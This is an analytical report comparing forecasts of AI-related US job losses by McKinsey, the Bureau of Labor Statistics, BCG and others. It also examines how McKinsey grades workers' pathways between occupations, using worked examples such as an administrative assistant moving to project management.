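| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | −200,600 | −6.5 | $32,880 |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −156,200 | −6.0 | $45,010 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −141,800 | −5.3 | $44,770 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | −114,100 | −6.0 | $47,540 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −85,600 | −5.6 | $50,670 |
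| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −33,600 | −25.5 | $41,340 |
| Hand packers and packagers | 555,500 | −27,500 | −5.0 | $36,280 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 323,600 | −13,200 | −4.1 | $99,130 |

No occupation outside the list loses more than about 13,000 jobs. The thirty occupations on the list lose about 1.3 million together, and McKinsey's 11 million is more than eight times that total. Adding the smaller declines would narrow the gap but still leave it large.

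The Bureau's list supports the pay pattern. In 24 of the 30 occupations, median pay is below the national median of $50,980, and those 24 account for about nine in ten of the lost jobs. So the finding that job losses fall mostly on lower-paid work does not depend on McKinsey's assumptions about AI. Many of the losses are in the lower middle of the pay scale, though, since bookkeeping clerks earn almost exactly the national median and secretaries only a little less.

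The difference in size comes mainly from how each forecaster treats technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes technology will progress at about its historical pace, and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. Its forecasters say they have no data on how much AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another, and prefer not to guess. They warn that if technology advances much faster than before, their methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results."

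This caution shows in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for office and administrative support. For 2024 to 2034, the Bureau expected a loss of 761,900 jobs. A year later, after large improvements in what AI agents could do, it expected a loss of 752,100. The official figure is a reasonable estimate if AI spreads through offices as earlier software did, but it is poor evidence against a faster decline because the forecasters chose not to model one.

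### What employers had done by late 2026

Customer service employment was already shrinking much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for the decade to 2035. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to Bureau figures in the Daily Herald. That is almost as many jobs as the Bureau expects the occupation to lose over the whole decade. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive work fell by 31,030, or 1.8 percent, about three times the projected yearly pace.

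The survey behind these figures pools employers' answers from three years, so one-year changes are approximate. But The Economist also finds large declines over a longer period, with employment since January 2023 down about 10 percent among customer service workers and roughly 15 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants. Ruth's occupation may have shrunk more in under four years than the Bureau expects it to over the next ten years.

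Other occupations that once looked just as vulnerable have grown. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of paralegals rose by about 11 percent and the number of market research analysts by 6 percent, compared with a national average of around 2.5 percent. One possible reason is that AI makes their services cheaper, so customers buy more of them.

Job advertisements show a similar split. Goldman Sachs economists found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and had fallen more gradually where AI assists workers or has little effect. PwC, which like McKinsey sells advice on AI, found in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) that US job postings rose in 2025 at every level of AI exposure. However, they rose by only about 8 percent in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 12 to 16 percent in the other three.

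The best-known payroll research is about young workers. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in some highly exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less-exposed jobs, Gioino reports. That shortfall can be larger than the actual fall in employment. If both groups started at 100 workers and the less-exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent shortfall would leave about 89 workers in the exposed jobs, a fall of 11 percent.

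The Economist, however, describes young workers as "holding up remarkably well," because unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds is unusually close to the overall rate. Both findings can be right, because graduates who fail to get office jobs don't count as unemployed if they work in a restaurant, or if they go back to college and stop looking for work.

Employers blame AI for few of their job cuts. In 2026 American companies have announced about 16,000 AI-related cuts a month, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an employment consultancy. That is about 1 percent of the roughly 1.7 million workers employers let go in a typical month. Stated reasons are weak evidence in either direction, because some executives would rather credit AI than admit to falling sales, and others would rather not mention AI to their staff. Companies also have no cut to announce when they leave a job unfilled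 after someone quits.

### Whose jobs, and whether AI is the cause

The losses so far match only part of McKinsey's forecast. Customer service representatives and secretaries earn less than the national median, which fits the model, but they earn about $12,000 to $15,000 a year more than cashiers. Some of the weakness is in higher-paid work. Hiring in professional and business services is about 10 percent below its 2015–19 average, and Microsoft and Meta are reducing staff.

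There is less sign of job losses in the low-paid physical work on McKinsey's list, such as packing and dishwashing. The Economist put unemployment at 4.1 percent in September 2026, which makes a collapse in such work unlikely, though smaller losses would barely change that rate. Office workers have been affected first, as one would expect if software spreads faster than robots. The forecast for warehouses and kitchens remains largely untested.

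It is harder to say how much of the office decline AI has caused. The Economist counts the lost secretarial and customer service jobs from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, but also after a sharp rise in interest rates and a burst of pandemic hiring. Either could have cut office jobs without AI. The Stanford comparison between exposed and less-exposed jobs accounts for shocks that hit both equally, but it can't by itself rule out a shock that hit exposed jobs harder, as higher borrowing costs did at many software companies.

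Some of the difference may also predate generative AI. PwC found that by 2025, job postings had risen to 4.7 times their 2012 level in the least exposed quarter of occupations, but only 1.9 times in the most exposed quarter. Most of that period came before ChatGPT. A better test would follow similar firms that adopted AI at different times, to see whether the early adopters cut the same occupations first.

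The number of jobs that AI creates is also uncertain. The Economist credits AI with around one million new American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI since mid-2023. It judges the gain large enough to offset weaker back-office hiring as well. But it concedes that AI did not create every job in its count, and the layoff figure excludes positions that employers left unfilled, so the net gain could be smaller.

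## How earlier and rival forecasts compare

McKinsey has published estimates of this kind since 2017. At face value, they fell from as much as a third of the American workforce to 7 percent during the years when AI improved the most.

| Published | Workers who may need a new occupation | End year | Share of workforce | Main cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Up to about 55 million | 2030 | Up to one-third | Automation |
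| 2019 (pre-pandemic baseline) | About 13 million | 2030 | About 8% | Automation |
| 2021 | About 17 million | 2030 | 10% | Changes that the pandemic sped up |
| 2023 | 11.8 million | 2030 | 7.5% | Automation, including generative AI, and online shopping |
| 2026 | 11 million (6 to 16 million) | 2035 | 7% | AI, other automation and structural trends |

In *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (2017), McKinsey estimated that up to a third of the 2030 US workforce might need new skills and a new occupation. That was the upper end of a range so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Worldwide, McKinsey estimated that 375 million people would switch between broad categories of work in its fastest scenario, 75 million in its midpoint scenario, and fewer than 10 million in a slower one.

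Fox Business' *Study finds 1 in 10 U.S. workers may have to switch jobs* puts the 2021 forecast at about 17 million, or one worker in ten. The article calls this a 28 percent increase from 3.8 million, but such an increase would give less than 5 million. The 3.8 million is almost certainly the size of the increase, which puts the pre-pandemic figure at about 13 million. The table uses that figure for 2019, though McKinsey's July 2019 report may have had a slightly different number.

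### From 17 million to 12 million

The estimate fell between 2021 and 2023 because the later forecast started from a later date. In *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues (2023) forecast 11.8 million changes of occupation after 2022 and estimated that 8.6 million had already happened since 2019. They compared the total, about 20 million, with the earlier forecast, which it exceeded by almost a quarter.

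The sum is a little unreliable because its two parts seem to be calculated differently. For past changes, Ellingrud and colleagues subtracted estimated retirements from each occupation's losses, but their definition of future transitions doesn't mention retirements.

McKinsey also changed how it described the 12 million. In 2023 Ellingrud and colleagues wrote that change was coming "even faster and on an even bigger scale than expected." Ten months later, McKinsey's *A new future of work* gave almost the same number and called it "in line with the prepandemic norm." The two descriptions give opposite impressions, but they are compatible if the pandemic years were unusually turbulent and the rest of the decade was expected to be ordinary.

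### Why faster AI did not raise the number

The 2026 estimate of 11 million transitions by 2035 is only slightly lower than the 2023 estimate of 12 million by 2030, but it covers about ten years instead of eight. The yearly figure therefore falls by about a quarter, from about 1.5 million to 1.1 million. At the 2023 pace, ten years would bring nearly 15 million transitions, which is still within the 2026 range.

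Better AI should have raised the estimate of workers needing new occupations, and McKinsey did assume much higher adoption in 2026 than in 2023. Its 2023 midpoint was 29.5 percent of US work hours automated by 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 55.3 percent. Its 2026 base case implies roughly 55 percent by 2035, which is near the top of the earlier range but five years later.

The assumption about how much labor employers cut when they automate moved the other way. In the 2026 model, they cut labor for only about two-fifths of the hours they automate. The 2023 methodology treats automation as a one-for-one substitute for labor, at least in its productivity calculations. If the same rule applied to labor demand, automating 29.5 percent of hours would have removed 29.5 percent of the work, equal to about 47 million of the 158 million jobs in 2022. In the 2026 model, employers automate nearly twice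 that share of hours but cut work equal to only 36 million jobs, compared with about 94 million under the 2023 rule.

This is the most likely explanation for the lower yearly figure, though only comparing the two full models would settle it. One factor Ramírez and colleagues list behind their estimate is that automation does not reduce labor demand "on a one-for-one basis."

McKinsey's estimate of how much work machines could do has hardly changed despite the progress of AI. Ellingrud and colleagues put the technical potential for automation at 62 percent of work hours in 2023. The institute's November 2025 estimates ranged from 57 to 65 percent, with a midpoint of 61. One reason may be that improvement beyond the level an activity requires adds nothing to the measure. For example, a system that can draft a passable letter gets the same score for letter writing as one that can run a whole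 correspondence department.

Other changes make the two totals harder to compare. The 2023 model included the shift to clean energy, which McKinsey expected to remove 3.5 million jobs and create 4.2 million. Ramírez and colleagues name the AI boom among their main factors, but not clean energy. McKinsey previously expected transportation jobs to grow 9 percent by 2030, but now expects transportation to be one of the three largest sources of decline.

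McKinsey also redrew its occupational groups, increasing the number from 17 to 22. Finer groups should mean that more transitions cross between groups, but the share that do fell from about three-quarters in 2023 to seven in ten. With this many changes, the 11 million is better read as a new estimate than as a correction of the old one.

### The record so far

The 2023 forecasts run to 2030, and about half that period has passed. Ellingrud and colleagues expected the number of jobs to fall by 1.6 million for clerks, 830,000 for retail salespeople, 710,000 for administrative assistants and 630,000 for cashiers by 2030.

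The forecast can be checked most closely for administrative assistants, Ruth's occupation. A loss of 710,000 would be roughly a third of them, so an even decline would have reached about 17 percent by late 2026. The Economist's figures show a fall of about 15 percent since January 2023, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers shows a much slower decline of 1.8 percent in the year to May 2025. Depending on which count is right, the decline is either close to the forecast pace or well behind it.

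Customer service representatives were also among the ten occupations that McKinsey expected to lose the most jobs, and their number has fallen by about 10 percent since January 2023. Software developers were among the ten with the largest expected gains. According to McKinsey's rival Boston Consulting Group (BCG), their headcount rose steadily in the three years after ChatGPT appeared.

The forecast for paralegals was the most clearly wrong. In 2017 McKinsey named paralegal work as a field where automation could displace a lot of labor, and Ellingrud and colleagues also thought the occupation was likely to decline, but it grew by about 11 percent between 2023 and 2025. The forecast for accountants may also prove wrong. They were on the 2023 list of the ten largest projected declines, but Ramírez and colleagues use accounting as their example of a profession that survives automation.

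Ellingrud and colleagues got the direction right for offices and shops, but extending the existing trend would have done as well. Employment in customer service and sales was already 8 percent below its 2019 level when they made their forecast. The paralegal forecast is a better test of the model because it depended on what AI could do, and it has been wrong so far. This is also a reason to think McKinsey was right to assume less displacement per automated hour in 2026.

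McKinsey underestimated how quickly the technology itself would advance. Before generative AI, its researchers didn't expect computers to match the median person at understanding natural language until about 2028 at the earliest. Ellingrud and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this was already happening.

In 2017 McKinsey expected middle-income occupations in rich countries to lose the most jobs, and some low-paid ones, such as nursing assistants, to grow. Its later reports instead put most of the risk on the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs. The losses so far, among secretaries and customer service staff, look more like the 2017 forecast.

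### A model of roles and a survey of employers

BCG sells much the same advice as McKinsey and has the same commercial interest in the subject, but it built its 2026 forecast differently. It divides about 165 million US jobs into some 1,500 roles and estimates how much of each role's work current AI could do, which averages 40 percent. It then sets aside the roles below that average. For the remaining roles, which account for 43 percent of jobs, it considers whether AI replaces or assists the worker and whether customers buy more when the product gets cheaper.

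BCG considers call center representatives easy to replace because much of their work follows a script, and customers don't call more often when calls become cheaper to answer. Software engineers are harder to replace, and demand for their work can grow because companies have long lists of programs they would like to build. BCG puts about 12 percent of jobs in the same category as call center representatives. In another 12 percent, including insurance sales agents, automation replaces workers while demand grows, and BCG expects the losses to fall mainly on junior staff.

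BCG estimates job losses by multiplying the number of workers in a role by the share of their work that AI could do. If AI could do 60 percent of the work of a million call center representatives, BCG would count 600,000 jobs as vulnerable. If the share were the same for a million insurance agents, BCG would multiply again by a factor between 0.5 and 1 to allow for extra sales, and count between 300,000 and 600,000. If 60 percent were typical of both kinds of role, the total would be 11 to 14 percent of all US jobs, close to BCG's published result of 10 to 15 percent, or about 17 million to 25 million jobs.

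BCG gives the date as five years away "or perhaps further in the future," which is vague for a number that executives will plan around. The calculation includes no estimate of how fast employers will adopt AI, and it leaves out most robots and any AI more capable than today's. BCG writes that its categories would have to change if AI could do open-ended work that needs judgment, and it names software engineering as a role that might change category. AI agents took on much longer software tasks during 2026, so that classification may already need review.

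BCG's forecast leaves out robots, which changes the workers it counts as at risk. Its method treats work that needs a physical presence as hard to automate, so it would mostly exclude hand packers and dishwashers, whose jobs McKinsey expects to decline. BCG does count certain financial analysts among the workers AI could replace, because companies produce a fairly fixed number of reports no matter how little the analysis costs. Its forecast job losses extend further up the pay scale than McKinsey's.

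The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* draws on a survey of what more than 1,000 large companies around the world expect. It projects that 92 million jobs will disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones will appear. These figures are worldwide and cover every cause, from aging to trade, so they can't be compared directly with McKinsey's US estimate. Employers know their own plans better than a modeler does, but they know much less about what their competitors will do, and the survey leaves out companies that don't exist yet.

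### Economists at either end

Some economists think all of these numbers are far too high. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of US tasks, and that employers would find it profitable to automate only about a quarter of those within ten years. That comes to just under 5 percent of tasks. McKinsey's figure, which covers all kinds of automation, is 55 percent of hours.

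Acemoglu's reason is that a machine that can do a task won't replace a worker if it costs more, and many tasks are too small or too varied to be worth the expense. This is a sound objection to any forecast that infers job losses directly from what AI can do, but his figure for profitable automation came from research on computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a custom system. An office that subscribes to a general AI model avoids much of that expense. The estimate is also from 2024, before AI agents could do most of what they can do now.

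At the other end, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy that eventually reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people do. In the model, wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages fall steeply if automation outpaces the growth of capital or reaches the last tasks. Korinek and Suh explored versions in which AGI arrives within 20 years and within five.

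They offer scenarios and don't claim to know which one will happen. But their work challenges McKinsey's assumption, which Acemoglu doesn't dispute, that growing occupations will need people and the only difficulty is getting workers into them. If machines could also do the work of a nurse or an electrician, changing occupations would help workers little, and the number of transitions would no longer measure the problem.

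### What each number counts

The forecasts are easy to confuse because they all sound like estimates of how many jobs AI will take.

| Forecast | What it counts | Number | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2026 | Workers whose tasks change substantially | More than 70% | 2035 |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Work that automation removes, before growth | 36 million jobs' worth, or 21% | 2035 |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Workers who may need a new occupation, after growth | 11 million, or 7% | 2035 |
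| BCG, 2026 | Jobs that AI changes substantially | 50–55% | Two to three years |
| BCG, 2026 | Jobs that current AI could eliminate | 10–15% | About five years, or later |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Jobs that disappear worldwide, from all causes | 92 million | 2030 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Tasks that employers automate with AI | Just under 5% of tasks | Ten years |

McKinsey expects automation to remove more work than BCG does, partly because its estimate includes robots and looks further ahead. McKinsey's figure is 21 percent before it counts new demand for workers, such as nurses for an aging population and electricians to wire data centers. Counting that demand lowers the figure to 7 percent. BCG's 10 to 15 percent leaves out that demand and allows only for the extra demand that cheaper output creates in the same role.

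BCG and McKinsey have similar estimates of how much automatable work turns into lost jobs. In BCG's model, AI can do 40 percent of the work in the average job and 10 to 15 percent of jobs disappear, a ratio of 25 to 37.5 percent. McKinsey's ratio is 38 percent.

### What agreement is worth

That closeness is less impressive because neither firm measured the ratio. Both derived it from judgments about which tasks employers will hand over completely, and they used similar tools to make those judgments. Both start from O*NET's descriptions of the work in each occupation and scale their results to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs. If O*NET's description of clerks' work is some years out of date, both forecasts will be wrong about clerks in the same direction.

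Averaging forecasts reduces error much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose three forecasts each have a typical error of 5 million workers. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about 2.9 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is still about 4.7 million.

McKinsey's own reports overlap even more, since Ellingrud and colleagues state that their basic method follows the institute's work since 2017. The similarity between the 2023 and 2026 totals is therefore weak support for either. The World Economic Forum's survey is more independent because it doesn't begin with a list of tasks. But large companies hire consulting firms, so some executives who answer the survey may be repeating what a consultant told them.

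Several forecasters expect fewer customer service representatives. Their agreement is more convincing because employment records, which none of them produced, already show a decline.

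## How the report grades routes between occupations

McKinsey pairs shrinking occupations with growing ones to estimate how hard it will be for workers to move from one to the other, which counts of shrinking jobs don't show. It calls each possible move a pathway and grades it direct, winding or unpaved.

### Four tests and three grades

Ramírez and colleagues apply four tests to a pathway. The demand test is whether employers will need people in the new occupation. The skills test is skill overlap, the share of the new occupation's required skills that the worker already has. The pay test is whether the worker would earn at least as much as before. The time test is how long the worker would need to get any legally required credential.

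A direct pathway leads to a growing occupation with limited retraining and no loss of income. A winding pathway requires the worker to learn more new skills or accept a pay cut. An unpaved pathway involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials. Both winding and unpaved pathways can involve a pay cut, so the size of the cut presumably decides between them.

McKinsey's summary describes the grades in words. Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, says a direct pathway takes under six months of training and a winding one up to two years. Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, took these figures from another writer's summary of the report, so they are third-hand. They may also be applied too broadly, because McKinsey's time test covers only credentials that the law requires, while Neely writes about training in general. A worker who needed eight months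 to learn a trade but no license would pass McKinsey's time test for a direct pathway but fail Neely's. Neely calls the overlap on a direct pathway "strong" without giving a percentage.

The shares are on firmer ground. Neely reports that 14 percent of the workers have a direct pathway, 41 percent a winding one and 45 percent an unpaved one. The first and last figures match the "one in seven" and "almost half" in McKinsey's summary, and the 41 percent is what remains if every worker gets one grade. Applied to the 11 million, they give these numbers of people:

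| Grade of pathway | Share | Base case, 11 million | Low case, 6 million | High case, 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14% | 1.5 million | 0.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Winding | 41% | 4.5 million | 2.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Unpaved | 45% | 5.0 million | 2.7 million | 7.2 million |

The low and high columns assume that the shares stay the same, which is doubtful. Faster automation would push more occupations into decline, including some that are now destinations, so the direct share would probably fall as the total rose.

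Ramírez and colleagues write that every transitioning worker has a route into growing occupations, but they count even unpaved pathways as routes. They also warn that barriers can block a pathway of any grade in practice.

### One in seven of which workers?

McKinsey's summary is inconsistent about which workers the one-in-seven figure covers. One sentence gives it as a share of transitioning workers, but another starts with almost every worker in the US economy and then says that one in seven workers has a direct pathway. A seventh of the 11 million is about 1.5 million people, while a seventh of all employees is about 22 million.

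The 14 percent almost certainly refers to the smaller group, because Gioino, reporting on the November study, describes it as a share of the workers who may need to switch. Gioino also reports that about 10 percent of workers earning less than $38,000 a year have a direct path, compared with almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket.

That breakdown makes little sense for the workforce as a whole. If the top bracket is the best-paid fifth of employees and the workers under $38,000 are roughly the lowest-paid fifth, the top group would add 8 percentage points to the average (40 percent of 20 percent) and the bottom group another 2. For the average to be 14 percent, the middle three-fifths would have to add only 4 points. Fewer than 7 percent of them could then have a direct path, a smaller share than among the lowest paid.

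The figures for the 11 million workers are consistent. About 70 percent of these workers are in the two lowest-paid fifths, and if 10 percent of that group has a direct path, that accounts for 7 percentage points of the overall 14 percent. The other 7 points would come from the better-paid 30 percent of workers, so about 23 percent of them would have a direct path. That rate falls between 10 and 40 percent, as it should. About half of the workers with a direct path would therefore come from the better-paid group.

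The skills and time tests must explain why low earners do so badly, because the pay test is easiest for them to pass. A cashier could move into most occupations without a pay cut, unlike a network administrator. The mix of growing jobs widens the gap between low earners and higher earners, since most of those jobs pay well and resemble other well-paid work. Brookings' *Realism About Reskilling* (2019) had already found that low-wage workers had less opportunity than others, whether they stayed in an occupation or switched. It counted more than 53 million low-wage workers, or 44 percent of workers aged 18 to 64.

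### How to count shared skills

McKinsey refers to two systems for naming skills. One belongs to Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements, and the other is ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations. In research of this kind, software reads the advertisements for an occupation and matches their wording to standard names, so that "keeps the director's calendar" becomes "scheduling." The names that turn up often enough form the occupation's profile. An analyst can then compare two profiles:

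skill overlap = skills that both occupations require ÷ all skills that the new occupation requires

Suppose the profile for project managers has 12 skills, the profile for administrative assistants has nine, and seven appear in both. An assistant who wants to become a project manager has seven of the 12 required skills, an overlap of 58 percent. For a project manager who wants to become an assistant, the overlap is seven out of nine, or 78 percent. The shared skills are the same, but the project manager has fewer new ones to learn. (These profiles are invented, and real ones can be much longer.)

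The formula also makes occupations with short skill profiles look hard to leave. If advertisements for dishwashers mention four skills and those for home health aides mention 20, the overlap cannot exceed 20 percent, even if all four skills carry over. A restaurant owner advertising for a dishwasher is unlikely to list staying calm in a rush, lifting safely or turning up at five in the morning, though an aide needs to do these things too. Some of the measured distance between low-paid workers and growing jobs could come from how little employers write in advertisements for low-paid work.

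McKinsey's glossary defines overlap as a simple share of required skills, which also gives every skill the same weight. A worker who lacks the most important skill could therefore still score well. In the invented example, suppose each of the seven shared skills appears in 30 percent of advertisements for project managers, and each of the five missing ones in 60 percent. Weighted by how often employers mention them, the shared skills make up only 41 percent of the total.

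### Three moves

Catlin and Kutcher describe three moves in detail. They don't state a grade for each, so the grades in the last column below are inferred from McKinsey's definitions.

| Move | Skill overlap | Pay | Credentials | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | 58% | Substantial gain | Many postings require a degree and a certification | Direct or winding |
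| Packager to production fabrication | 52% | Meaningful raise | None | Winding |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | 20% | Little room for improvement | About a month of instruction, and often a longer course that employers prefer | Unpaved |

Ruth, the administrative assistant, already plans, schedules, coordinates operations, documents decisions and manages stakeholders. She would have to learn project-scheduling methods, process improvement, forecasting, quality management and business development. Catlin and Kutcher call this gap manageable and argue that the real obstacle is getting the credentials, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several years.

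The 58 percent overlap doesn't fully support their confidence, because it leaves 42 percent of the job uncovered. A project manager who can't forecast what a project will cost is not much use to an employer. The overlap doesn't show that Ruth can learn to do this, though she may well be able to.

The time test also leaves out credentials that employers want but no law requires. No law requires project managers to have a degree, so under McKinsey's definition the years Ruth might spend earning one don't count. Her pathway could get a good grade even if no employer would interview her without the degree. McKinsey treats such obstacles as barriers that can "twist or block" a pathway. More than half of the growing jobs that need a credential need it because employers prefer it, so this omission affects many routes.

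The packager can already lift, check quality and operate equipment such as forklifts. Production fabrication also requires mechanical assembly, drilling, fine motor skills, training on particular machines and more advanced quality control. This move depends heavily on the demand test, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects production occupations as a whole to shrink slightly. If fabrication followed the rest of production, the packager would be moving from one declining occupation to another.

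Catlin and Kutcher describe the 52 percent as the share of the packager's own skills that would transfer. The glossary's measure is the share of the *new* occupation's skills that the worker already has. If five of a packager's ten skills transfer to a fabrication job that requires 25, the share is 50 percent by the first measure and 20 percent by the second. Catlin and Kutcher were probably being informal, since their other two figures refer to the new job, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

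The dishwasher has only about 20 percent of the skills a home health aide needs and would have to learn to assist patients and help check their vital signs. Catlin and Kutcher present this as a harder move than Ruth's, but the certification takes about a month, and employers will need many more aides. A dishwasher who started the course in March could be working as an aide by May, before Ruth had started college.

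Skill overlap therefore measures how much a worker has to learn, but it is a poor guide to how long that takes, since five missing skills might take five afternoons or five years. A month of training would be short enough for a direct pathway under Neely's limits, and an aide's pay may be no lower than a dishwasher's, so the low overlap would be the main reason to give the move a worse grade. The new job's low pay is a better reason to hesitate, but the pay test doesn't register it because any job that pays as much as the old one passes.

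Someone with no savings may be unable to afford even short training. A cashier on median pay who trained full-time for six months would give up about $16,400 in wages. Catlin and Kutcher acknowledge that a worker with a child to care for can reasonably decline a move that would pay off over ten years if it starts with months without income. None of the four tests covers this cost directly.

### Distance

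Ramírez and colleagues recognize that people can be left without work even when jobs are plentiful, if the jobs are in the wrong places, but their four tests don't include location. A pathway can therefore pass all four and still lead to a job in another state. Seventy-six percent of growing jobs can't be done remotely. If the same share applies to the 16 million additional jobs in growing occupations, about 12 million of them will have to be done in person.

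How much this matters depends on the occupation. Old people live everywhere, so a dishwasher in a small town who became a home health aide could probably find a patient nearby. Electricians building a data center work on one site, and most of them have to find another after it opens. The urbanist Richard Florida told Gioino that manual work tends to spread almost evenly across the country, while cognitive work concentrates in big cities. If so, Ruth would have far more project manager openings within reach in Chicago than two hours outside it.

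Florida also argues that people readily move for opportunity, and mentions Canadians leaving Toronto for Miami. But people who move for low taxes and good weather usually have money and some choice of employer. A packer whose spouse has a job and whose mother looks after the children would find it harder to move. If a third of the 1.5 million workers with direct pathways could not reach a suitable job from home, the number who could use those pathways would fall to about 1 million. The third is only an illustration, but even a much smaller share would matter because so few workers have direct pathways.

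### Whether listed skills predict hires

The grades are useful only if employers hire people who move along the pathways that score well. Job advertisements are indirect evidence of whom employers hire, because an employer may copy last year's text, list every skill an ideal candidate might have, or hire someone through a personal connection.

McKinsey's own trend figures give some reason for doubt. Since 2022, according to Ramírez and colleagues, demand has grown elevenfold for AI fluency and fivefold for adaptability, and has tripled for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn. The rise in AI fluency is plausible given how the technology has spread, but it is harder to believe that jobs in 2026 needed five times as much adaptability as jobs in 2022, when many offices were still working out how to reopen. If the figures come from job advertisements, as skills data usually do, much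 of the increase is probably a change in the words employers use, which would raise the measured overlap between any two occupations whose employers had adopted the same words.

The method also assigns the same skills to everyone in an occupation, so an assistant in her first month would have the same pathways as one who has run a department for ten years. This is a serious simplification, since people learn a lot at work. The World Economic Forum's *No such thing as a dead-end job, new McKinsey research finds* (2022) reports the institute's estimate that skills gained through experience account for 40 to 43 percent of average lifetime earnings in the United States, Britain and Germany. The average for an occupation may still be about right, but it will understate the prospects of the most experienced workers and overstate those of the newest.

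McKinsey could test the grades against work histories. If skills didn't matter, an occupation with 2 percent of all jobs should attract about 2 percent of the people who leave clerical work. If it attracts 8 percent, the move is four times as common as expected from the occupation's size. Repeating this comparison for thousands of pairs of occupations would show whether the moves that score well on overlap are also the ones people make. Analysts could then check whether overlap still predicts moves among occupations with similar pay and credentials.

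Even a close match between skill overlap and past moves would not show that employers hire on the skills they list. The same match could appear if employers hired people from familiar backgrounds and then described those backgrounds in their job advertisements. Only employers who hire on skills would take a well-matched worker from an unfamiliar background.

### How many people can use one route

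Suppose project manager is the best available move for 300,000 administrative assistants, 200,000 office clerks and 100,000 bookkeepers, and employers add 150,000 project manager jobs. Each of the 600,000 workers would have a pathway with a good grade, but at most one in four could take one of the new jobs, and recent graduates would want those jobs too.

McKinsey's demand test, which it calls "destination demand," could check whether an occupation is growing or compare its openings with the number of people who might apply. The rest of the summary suggests that it only checks for growth. Ramírez and colleagues write that almost every worker in the economy has at least one pathway to a new job. There are about 157 million employees and 16 million additional jobs in growing occupations, so there can't be a separate opening for each worker with a pathway.

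If the same is true of the one in seven, then 1.5 million workers could make an easy move when each is considered separately, but fewer could if they all tried at once. Retirements would help, because growing occupations also have to replace people who leave, and the 16 million doesn't include those vacancies. Competition is likely to be strongest for well-paid jobs. Few people compete to become home health aides, which is partly why a dishwasher could become one so quickly.

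### Other maps of the same ground

The World Economic Forum's *Towards a Reskilling Revolution* (2018) used a similar method eight years earlier. The Forum worked with BCG and Burning Glass Technologies, a job-advertisement company that later became part of Lightcast, to score how similar pairs of American occupations were. It then looked for moves into occupations that had stable prospects and paid at least as well as the worker's old one. Its tests for skills, demand and pay are much the same as McKinsey's, and some of the two reports' data has a common origin.

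The results sound far more cheerful in one summary on the World Economic Forum's website, which gave the average American worker at least 48 new career pathways. This is compatible with McKinsey's one in seven, because the Forum's figure is the number of destinations per worker, while McKinsey's is the share of workers with at least one easy move. Some workers may also have very few options even if the average is 48, and a worker with 48 options is still stuck if each has a long queue of applicants. The Forum's exercise also covered workers in general, most of whom didn't need to move, whereas McKinsey's shares describe people in shrinking occupations.

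McKinsey's *Understanding how American workers progress to higher-wage jobs*, a study begun in 2019, starts instead by mapping moves that people had actually made out of low-wage, declining jobs, and looks for advances that many of them had achieved. Markle's *Unlocking Job Progressions* (2022) brought this approach to the Rework America Alliance, a group whose partners include McKinsey, the National Urban League and the workforce center of the Atlanta Federal Reserve.

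If thousands of cashiers have become pharmacy technicians, a map of real moves shows that some employers will hire a cashier for that job, however little the two sets of advertisements have in common. The map also reflects distance, lost wages and employers' prejudices, because these stopped some people from moving. But it includes only the people who succeeded. If 50,000 people tried a move and 5,000 made it, the map shows only the 5,000, so the route looks encouraging even though most people who tried it failed. The map also reflects past employers and technology, so it can't include a route into an occupation that is only now growing.

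McKinsey's grades leave out the intermediate jobs through which many people without degrees reach well-paid ones. Labor researchers call these gateway jobs. For example, a retail salesperson might spend three years in customer service before becoming an office supervisor, a job few employers would have offered them straight from the shop floor. The direct move from sales to supervision would get a poor grade, even though each of the two smaller moves might be manageable.

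Many gateway jobs are office jobs, where McKinsey expects the largest losses. Customer service and administrative work have long let people without degrees leave shops and restaurants for better pay. These jobs fail the demand test as destinations because they are shrinking. Avoiding them is reasonable for somebody choosing a job for the next 20 years, but employers still hire in shrinking occupations, and three years in one may be enough to qualify for the next job. The larger worry is for workers who haven't yet reached a gateway job. If those jobs disappear, a salesperson loses a route to supervision even though sales and supervision have changed very little. A count of people in declining occupations would miss that loss if the salesperson's own job survived.

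### Why six in seven do not face a pay cut

The report grades a move as a direct pathway only if it meets several conditions, so a move can miss that grade for reasons other than pay. The finding that one worker in seven can move into a growing job without a pay cut therefore doesn't imply that the other six must take a pay cut.

The packager, for example, would earn more in fabrication but has a lot to learn, so the move probably counts as winding. Ruth's move might also miss the direct grade, even though she would get a substantial raise. Of every 100 transitioning workers, 86 have no direct pathway, and the definitions alone would allow any number of those 86, from none to all, to face lower pay.

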